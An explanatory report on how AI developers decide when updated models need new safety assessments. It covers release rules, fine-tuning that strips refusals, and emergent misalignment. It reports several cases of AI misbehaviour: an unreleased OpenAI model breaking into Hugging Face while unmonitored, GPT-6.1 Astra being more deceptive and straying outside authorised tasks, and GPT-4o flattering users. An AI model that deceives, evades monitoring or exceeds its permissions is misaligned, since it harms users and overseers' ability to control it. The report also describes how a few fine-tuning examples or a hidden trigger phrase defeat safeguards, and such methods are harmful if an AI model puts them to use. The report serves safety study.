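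When this version came out in April 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called it clearly better than the old one. It also objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no required level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A similar objection applies to the rule about changes, which gives no figures for "plausible" or "significant". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a new version in August 2026 because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI was still applying the framework's "Critical" threshold in September.

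### How fixed intervals gave way to judgement

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new evaluations every three months to catch improvements made after a model's main training. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

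Effective compute combines the computation used in training with improvements in training methods. If a better method gets the same result from half the operations, a training run of the old size counts as twice the effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April version, gives the example of a threefold increase in computation and a threefold gain in efficiency, for a ninefold increase in all. If that much progress took a year, and models improved smoothly, the time needed to reach a multiple *m* would be

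**t = ln(m) ÷ ln(9) years**

A fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months and a sixfold increase nearly ten months, so a time limit of three or six months would run out first. The compute multiple would matter only if a company made a sudden jump, such as a much larger training run.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to get a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if automated tests in risky domains showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no good way to measure the effect of fine-tuning. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, though the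 Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

Until October 2024, the time limit was three months. In an account of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished its latest evaluations three days late. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the shorter three-month interval forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

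That is a good reason to test less often, since a rushed test may miss the change it was meant to find. But because the date was fixed, Anthropic could tell that it was three days late and had to say so. It is much harder to show that a company is late if it promised to test after a "significant" change.

Anthropic dropped both conditions when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It said the rewrite drew on more than two years' experience and was meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). In the April version, the company adds that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also argues that a developer that paused alone might let less careful rivals set the pace of development. These are reasons to avoid rigid commitments about thresholds and safeguards, but they don't explain why a company couldn't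 keep a deadline for retesting.

Anthropic keeps part of the old timetable in a different form. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that add significantly to the risk of serious misalignment or automated research. A report may leave out events from the 30 days before publication, so a model released the day after the cut-off might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months, although Anthropic would normally publish a system card for it.

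Anthropic must publish an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is when it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any of those models. Anthropic then has 30 days from its own determination to publish, so a slow internal assessment also delays the deadline.

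In April, Anthropic compared a new public model only with the models in its latest Risk Report, but the wording had changed by July. Suppose that report covers model A, model B is 15% better than A on some test, and model C is 15% better than B, which makes C 32% better than A. If Anthropic considered 25% significant, C would need a new analysis under the April wording, but not under the July wording if Anthropic had published an analysis of B's risks. Readers would at least have that analysis, but several modest improvements could add up to a large one without the rule ever requiring a new analysis.

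Google DeepMind also moved away from fixed multiples. The third version of its framework, from September 2025, calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model externally, and another when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Small updates don't need a full assessment, but Google has to decide which updates are small.

### How much each rule leaves to the company

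The table includes Anthropic's 2025 rule, which no longer applies, for comparison.

| Framework | What leads to a new assessment or report | Comparison | Who decides | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | A deployment that might reach a dangerous capability level that existing safeguards don't address; a significant change in deployment conditions | Existing reports on capabilities and safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group rules on unclear cases; leadership decides on release | Results for major deployments, sometimes redacted |
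| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds; a six-monthly check | The last Model Report | OpenAI; the board of its Irish company oversees risk for EU purposes | System cards or other reports at launch |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements | The last model to get a comprehensive assessment | The Responsible Scaling Officer could order extra assessments | Key evaluation material, without sensitive details |
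| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months since the last Risk Report; a significantly more capable public model; a significantly riskier internal one | All models whose relevant risks it has analysed in public | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Redacted Risk Reports and analyses of individual models |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A first external release; a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | The earlier version | Internal governance bodies | Model cards, and separate safety reports for some models |

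Anthropic's 2025 rule left the company the least discretion. Anyone could tell when six months had passed, although only Anthropic could calculate effective compute. The officer could add an assessment but not cancel one. The July 2026 policy still sets a firm six-month limit for publishing a report, but between reports Anthropic decides for itself whether a model is significantly more capable or riskier.

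OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires more judgement than Anthropic's old rule but covers more kinds of change. If Anthropic had made Larch, adding web and code tools would not clearly count as publicly releasing a more capable model, so the next Risk Report might be the first to consider the tools. Anthropic also promises to keep its safeguards as a Risk Report describes them or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report, so a change such as August's loosening of Fable 5's biology filters can take effect months before Anthropic has to publish an assessment of it.

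OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is worded just as flexibly, but the law limits how the company can use that flexibility. The EU's AI Office can dispute OpenAI's view that nothing has materially undermined a report, and SB 53 forbids large developers to break their own published frameworks. However, the framework makes no firm commitment to the light evaluations or their trigger points, which makes those provisions harder to break.

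Anthropic has an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The policy limits this review to procedure, so the reviewer can check whether a Risk Report appeared on time but wouldn't determine whether a model was significantly more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report itself when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can also request an outside review of a Risk Report.

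### GPT-4.1: an update without a system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for being open about safety testing. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, argued that the model's improved performance made a safety report more important.

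OpenAI gave a fuller reply in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said that the model introduced no new ways of interacting and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. OpenAI had already published safety results for o3.

Whether GPT-4.1 needed its own system card depended on which model it was compared with. It was a substantial advance over GPT-4o, which came out 11 months earlier. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the tasks on a software engineering benchmark, while GPT-4o solved 33.2%. But GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3, so if o3 was safe enough to release, GPT-4.1 was probably no more dangerous in the areas where o3's results were reassuring. However, o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1, so on the day GPT-4.1 was released, customers had no card for it or for o3, the model that was supposed to make one unnecessary. A comparison of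 intelligence also can't show whether two models refuse dangerous requests equally often.

OpenAI may have tested GPT-4.1 thoroughly without publishing the results in a system card. The Preparedness Framework, published the next day, would not have settled the argument. In it, OpenAI gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but doesn't define the term, and it promises to publish results only for "major deployments". The company could therefore exempt an update from the framework by deciding that it was neither at the frontier nor an unexpectedly large advance, or test the update and then decide that its release was too minor for a public report.

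SB 53 goes by training compute, so calling a model non-frontier would not settle whether the law requires a transparency report. If GPT-4.1 came out today, OpenAI would have to publish one if the model had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, even if o3 were far better, but not if it had used less.

### Claude Opus 4.6: a report before the threshold

Anthropic faced a similar doubt in February 2026 and chose to publish. Its policy then required a written case about the risks of misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said that the level was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

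When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Anthropic says it published a report for Opus 4.6 for this reason. Running two models side by side and comparing them is easier than deciding whether one of them could replace a junior researcher. The word "clearly" leaves some room for argument, but a company that uses this kind of trigger doesn't have to settle the harder question before it writes a report.

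### Astra: an update that OpenAI stopped

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing, while the company's monitoring wasn't running on that model. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. By OpenAI's own account, then, this was a forecasting mistake, not the understating of risks to save time or money that people who worry about developers' discretion often suspect. A rule that covered only models OpenAI's staff believed to be dangerous would have failed in the same way.

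OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers examine every token as the model works and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, which adds roughly 20% to the computation. Because the trigger is a comparison with a known model, staff no longer have to guess whether the next research model could break into another company's computers, though they still have to judge whether it is as capable as Sol. In September OpenAI called for safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would mean no one has to decide whether the latest round of training was significant.

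By then OpenAI was preparing a more dangerous model, Astra. *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, designated it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company now reviews models as they move from research to staff use and then to the public, and says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

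The reported faults in GPT-6.1 were in its behaviour, so a rule based only on whether the update was more capable than the previous Astra might have let it through. So might a rule that treated an incremental version as covered by its predecessor's assessment. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can argue that its safeguards are sufficient by showing that a model gives very few signs of deception or scheming. If the company had relied on that argument for Astra, tests that found more deception in GPT-6.1 would have invalidated the argument for the update, however capable the update was. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which part of its rules led to the decision.

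The decision shows that a company can use its discretion to stop an update as well as to allow one. But the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI had recently suffered a public security breach, and when the news came out it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because of another incident. It may be less willing to lose a month of sales after a year without such incidents.

Outsiders also don't know what score GPT-6.1 needed, how far short it fell, or whether GPT-6.2 is a corrected version of the same weights or a separately trained model. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to publishing results for major deployments, but a shelved model is never deployed. A company can therefore follow its framework without publicly recording a failed update, so readers can't calculate how often its reviews reject updates.

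## Fine-tuning and other changes to the weights

Faults in behaviour reportedly stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and further training can change a model's behaviour even when its skills stay much the same. Fine-tuning on a hundred examples teaches a model very little, but it can weaken refusals that the developer used thousands or even millions of examples to build. What a release gate can do about this depends on whether the model is trained by its developer, by a customer of the developer's fine-tuning service, or by someone who has downloaded the weights.

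### How a little training weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, ran an early experiment that later work still builds on. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

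| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 examples meant to weaken refusals, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training GPT-3.5 on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The Alpaca result matters more for ordinary customers because nobody designed that dataset to weaken a model's safety. GPT-3.5 gave the worst kind of answer to about 18 of the 330 requests before training on Alpaca and about 105 afterward.

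Both models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could raise the share of harmful requests a model answered from near zero to as much as 85.7%. In a parallel test, accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

Their explanation is that safety training leaves a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects in place and adds a route from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. Before a model writes the first word of its reply, it gives every possible word a score. Guo and colleagues took the highest score among words that typically begin a refusal, and subtracted the highest score among words that typically begin a compliant answer:

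**m = best refusal score − best compliance score**

A positive *m* makes a refusal more likely. In an invented example, Larch gives "Sorry" a score of 12 and "Sure" a score of 10. If these were the only two possible words, Larch would refuse 88% of the time under the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities. If fine-tuning raises the score for "Sure" to 13 and leaves "Sorry" at 12, Larch refuses only 27% of the time, even though its internal signal for refusing is as strong as before. Guo and colleagues saw something similar inside a fine-tuned model. The refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher.

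They also measured λ, the sensitivity of the model's output to small changes in its weights. A small step of size *s* in the most sensitive direction changes the output by roughly ½λ*s*². After the 100 harmless examples, λ in the last layer had grown by a factor of 11.2 for refusals but only 1.2 for science answers. A further step of the same size would change refusals about 11 times as much as before, and science answers only slightly more than before.

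The damage is often easy to repair, which supports this explanation. A few safety examples can restore refusals, and starting the model's reply with a fixed refusal phrase can halve the share of harmful answers without any training. But the damage is hard to prevent by inspecting the data. Guo and colleagues selected training examples in several ways, including at random, and all the selections weakened safety to a similar degree. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless examples can get past tools that screen for toxic content because the examples contain none.

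### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers that nobody asked for. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

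The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how often the problem occurs. Betley's team also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Neither produced the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Flawed code alone therefore didn't seem to be enough, and the apparent intent behind it mattered.

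Researchers at OpenAI reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers in each field made the model misbehave in general, while correct answers did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model. The team linked a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character in its initial training, and the bad advice led it to imitate an unpleasant one.

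Not every model reacts this way. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two became misaligned both times, but both had more than 200 billion parameters, so developers of very large models can take little reassurance from the low overall rate. The models usually learned the coding task before their behaviour deteriorated. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Developers can do this only if they save and test versions of the model during training.

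Those tests can miss the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of one part insecure code to four parts ordinary helpful answers. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers like code. Wang and colleagues had found that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed misalignment on their questions. Dubiński and colleagues still found it in some models after 10,000 such examples when prompts contained hints of code. A GPT-4.1 model trained on the "teaching" version of the insecure code, which had looked safe in the original study, also misbehaved when a prompt resembled its training data.

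Reviewers at a release gate therefore need to see the training data, or at least a good description of it. Otherwise they can't write test prompts that resemble it, and if they rely on a fixed set of questions, they may approve a model that misbehaves mainly in the setting its customer bought it for.

Some researchers doubt that the effect is as deep as it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends heavily on minor features of the training data. Misaligned models in that study seemed to recover after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. In *Position* (2026), models trained on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time, about as often as a model trained on deliberately bad code in another study (4.0%). Harmless data may really misalign models, or the usual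 test may count odd answers as malicious.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,202 items that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. The paper compares each fine-tuned model with the model it started from and, for 12 of 13 datasets, with a control trained on the same prompts but with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment. Fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often differed in which behaviours had become worse, so a rule that reopens a review when one overall score passes a limit would treat very different failures as the same.

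### Ordinary fine-tuning and the version a customer would use

Most customers fine-tune a model to do a job better, and the evidence on whether this makes it less safe is mixed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small open models on five harmless datasets and gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. One model became more harmful on average, the two largest were about as harmful as before, and the fourth often became less harmful. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on school mathematics.

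After training on multiple-choice science questions, the same model's rate seemed to rise to 48.7%. But the model now often answered dangerous requests with a single letter, as it had been trained to answer the science questions, and the automated judge marked many of these letters as unsafe. The safety score therefore counted the model's lost ability to hold a conversation as harmful advice. Results also depended on the benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics looked safer than the original on one set of requests and less safe on another.

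Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should start from a stated capability goal, choose the training settings that best meet it, as a real customer would, and then measure the resulting model's safety. In their experiments, harmful answers usually became more common during the first two passes through the data and then less common, while accuracy was generally highest after the fifth pass. A study that stopped after one pass would report a problem that the customer's finished model might not have. For the insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found the opposite, that misalignment appeared late in training. Reviewers therefore can't assume that either more or less training is safer, and should test the version that people will use.

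A capability goal also makes it easier to compare protective measures. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics in the ordinary way, it solved 68.5% of the problems and gave harmful answers to 6.9% of unsafe requests. They then applied a method that limits changes to the parts of the model linked with safety. The safest version gave harmful answers to 2.5% of unsafe requests but solved 49.7% of the problems. Another version gave harmful answers to 3.2% and solved 67.8%. A comparison based only on safety would favour the first version, although the second gets most of the safety benefit and loses less than one percentage point of accuracy. However, the method made another model worse at both science and safety.

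Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, found more damage from harmless training, partly because they searched for it. They tried up to 40 combinations of settings for each model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmless training brought one popular Llama model to an average harmfulness of 0.35. This search shows how harmful a careless or unlucky customer's model might become, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues' method gives a better idea of the result a competent customer will probably get. A company that lets thousands of customers fine-tune its model should plan for both.

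### When the developer updates its own model

The developer is in the best position to catch a bad update, since it has both the old and new weights and knows what it changed. But it can still miss one, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it soon withdrew. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) recounts that OpenAI traced the model's flattery to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new signal had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

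*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how a modest preference for agreement can grow during training. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward system learns to score such answers higher, and the model learns to produce more of them. In a common form of this training, a simple formula describes the result:

**new odds = old odds × e^(Δr/β)**

Here Δ*r* is the extra reward for a flattering answer, and β determines how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are flattering, which is odds of 1 to 4. If Δ*r*/β is 2, the share rises to 65%. If the developer halves β, which weakens the hold of the old behaviour, the share rises to 93% instead. The model may be no better or worse at mathematics or coding, in which case capability tests would not detect the change.

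OpenAI's trial with users was unlikely to catch the flattery because the trial and the new reward signal both partly measured whether people liked the answers. Some expert testers had doubts, but they had only their impressions as evidence, and the scores were good.

The company then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when test scores and user trials looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and an early trial for volunteers. These changes address the weakness in the original decision, which gave too little weight to concerns that hadn't been measured. A developer could go further and review the model whenever a new reward signal is added, regardless of capability scores. The engineers who add the signal know about it weeks before anyone can measure its effects, and they can ask what undesirable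 behaviour it might reward.

A developer can roll back an update only if it keeps the old version ready to run. Users may also want the old version back. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users who had become attached to GPT-4o complained in August 2025 that GPT-5 behaved differently, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Keeping an old model available also lets testers compare the new one with it, though they still need a statistical rule for deciding when a difference is real.

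### When a customer uses a fine-tuning service

With a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses the copy without receiving its weights. Developers have often not offered this service for their newest models. In November 2025, according to a comparison by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Anthropic offered it only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model. OpenAI offered it for the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini while its leading model was GPT-5. Google's service included Gemini 2.5 Pro, its top model at the time.

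A busy fine-tuning service might train thousands of copies a year, too many for anyone to assess fully, and most would be harmless. The EU's one-third compute rule wouldn't help find the dangerous ones, since ten examples can be enough to remove a model's refusals. A more practical approach is to approve the service, including the models it offers, the training methods it allows, its checks on customers' data and the tests that each copy must pass. The developer would need a new approval if it added a more capable model or a new training method, but not for each customer's job.

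Each check in such a service compensates for weaknesses in the others. Qi and colleagues tested the data checks available in 2023 on 100 openly harmful requests. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17, two other tools flagged 4 and 6, and GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100. But no tool, including GPT-4, flagged any of the ten subtler examples that had done nearly as much damage to GPT-3.5. Better screening would stop careless attackers, but it can't prevent harm caused by training on data that contains nothing harmful.

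The service can also add its own safety examples to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these with 100 harmful examples, the rate of the most harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still well above the original model's 1.8%.

Tests after training are more direct because they examine what the copy does, but they can also miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues trained a copy to behave well unless a prompt contained a secret phrase. It gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without the phrase and 63.3% of those with it. A tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed the copy. Dubiński and colleagues' results show that something similar can happen by accident, although in that case the service has the customer's data and can base tests on it.

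Approving a service therefore means accepting some rate of error. Suppose customers train 10,000 copies of Larch a year, and 100 of them have badly weakened refusals. If the data checks catch 20 and the tests catch 90% of the remaining 80, eight get through. If the tests also wrongly flag 2% of the 9,900 harmless copies, staff have to review 198 false alarms, which is manageable. The eight copies that get through still run on the developer's servers, where filters can block dangerous answers and the company can close an account.

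An outside reviewer could check these figures by secretly submitting harmful jobs. If the service caught 50 out of 50, its miss rate could still be as high as 5.8%, by the same calculation as for the acne prescriptions in Utah. The jobs would need to include subtle ones and hidden phrases, because otherwise a service that stops only obvious attacks would get a perfect score.

### When anyone can download the weights

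Once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no later point at which to require a review. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai among the companies that had published their leading models' weights. It found no safeguards against tampering in any of the published models it covered.

Safeguards of that kind don't yet work well anyway. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had special defences. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while preserving at least 90% of the model's general ability. In a smaller test, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with. The most successful of the five defences lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it left a model few people would choose to use, which scored 0.18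 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 0.45 without the defence.

Developers can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model or remove it later. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore removed knowledge, and that models can sometimes work out missing facts from related ones. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on refusals to justify publishing weights, and should be cautious about relying on missing knowledge. It needs to know what the model could do after a capable attacker retrained it.

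Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model through further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. OpenAI's staff played the part of an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then used the company's own reinforcement learning methods to make one version as good as possible at biology and another as good as possible at breaking into computers.

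Testing only the released version for biological risks would have been misleading. On one set of questions about biological threats, it scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and worse than OpenAI's o3 on every internal biology test but one, where it led by one point. In outside tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

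Training the model for cyber attacks raised its scores on professional hacking contests only slightly, by less than the margin of error. No version succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. Most failures came from general problems such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Letting the model try again helped, but the team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each contest problem to solve 75% of them.

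OpenAI had already judged o3 below the "High" level of danger in both fields. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach that level. The results contributed to the decision to publish.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their training dataset was small and included no examples of undiscovered flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolds, and more elaborate ones have improved results elsewhere. They also compared their retrained gpt-oss with rival open models that they had not retrained. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't weaken the finding that publication added little risk.

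Wallace and colleagues also raise a different problem with the comparison with rivals. If each developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, every release can pass while the total risk keeps rising. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level, prevents this as long as the company sticks to it. The test also reflects the methods of 2025, but attackers can keep the weights and use methods invented later. A developer should therefore want the retrained model to score far enough below the limit to allow for several years of progress.

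### Whether to test the most capable version of every model

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who criticised the missing GPT-4.1 system card, thinks developers should do this kind of test much more widely. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler argues that companies underestimate risk when they don't train and test versions specialised for dangerous tasks, such as designing a new biological weapon. When Adler wrote this, before the gpt-oss test, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and Adler found limited evidence that it was doing so. One commenter, who had worked on early tests of dangerous capabilities in 2022, recalled warning that the effort would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it.

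Another commenter replied that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist at release, because other people create it later by fine-tuning the model and building better scaffolds around it. Adler agreed that this was generally true but pointed out that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

The reply is a good reason not to treat any test as the upper limit of what a model can do, but a weak reason to skip the test, because a developer that has tried to strengthen its model still knows more than one that hasn't. How much testing each model needs is harder to decide. In the gpt-oss test, most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser, while expensive specialist training for hacking added almost nothing because the model already had a lot of general training. Testing a version without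 refusals therefore seems worthwhile for every frontier model. Adding specialist training and tools makes most sense before a developer publishes weights or opens a fine-tuning service, or when a model scores just below a danger threshold. If a model stays on the developer's servers and customers can't fine-tune it, an outsider would have to steal the weights to retrain it, but anyone with an account can build a better scaffold.

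## Scaffolding, tools and other changes outside the weights

Building a new scaffold around a model does not change its weights. In its first year, Larch got a new prompt, new tools and more computation per answer. A builder can also add memory, so the model keeps notes between sessions, or split a job among several copies of the model that each see only their own part. Permissions can change too, so a banking tool that first let Larch read an account balance might later let it send money.

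Some of these changes affect what the system can do, and others affect how it behaves. A better memory may help Larch finish a long job without making it more willing to help a criminal. A new prompt can make it abusive even if its capabilities stay the same. The evidence that scaffolds increase capability is strong, but their effects on safety behaviour are less consistent and harder to measure.

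### Measuring what a scaffold adds

Researchers often report how many points a new prompt or agent design added to a score, but ten points on a maths test and ten points on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted such results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement.

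Suppose a model trained with compute *C* gets a higher score once someone puts it in a scaffold, and a model without the scaffold would need compute *C′* to reach that score. Then

**compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C**

One case from Davidson and colleagues is LATS, a scaffold that has a model write code, run it, study the result and go back to try another approach. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 prompted with only a few solved examples. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train. By that estimate, the scaffold's gain was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS also made each problem about 80 times as expensive to run.

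Some of the improvements they studied involved fine-tuning. These three did not:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | From about 2 to more than 26, depending on the test | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on two sets of maths problems, less on others | Up to 10 times as much |
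| The LATS agent | More than 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times as much |

LATS would not add to the training compute that the EU and California count. But it improved HumanEval results more than a fourfold increase in effective compute would have, and Anthropic's 2025 policy treated an increase of that size as a reason for a full assessment.

The figures are rough and now dated. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one test doesn't mean that the model has improved as much in general. The measure also doesn't work when a model can't do a task without the scaffold, because there is no earlier score to compare with. One of their examples is an agent that planned chemical experiments and sent instructions to a laboratory robot. For a safety reviewer, a new ability like this may matter more than a gain on a coding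 test.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and scores higher by using fewer actions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). The summary list in ARC Prize's *Results* shows only the 100% score.

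ARC Prize explained the two setups when it tested the original GPT-6 Astra in September. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The setups therefore differ mostly in memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each effort setting.

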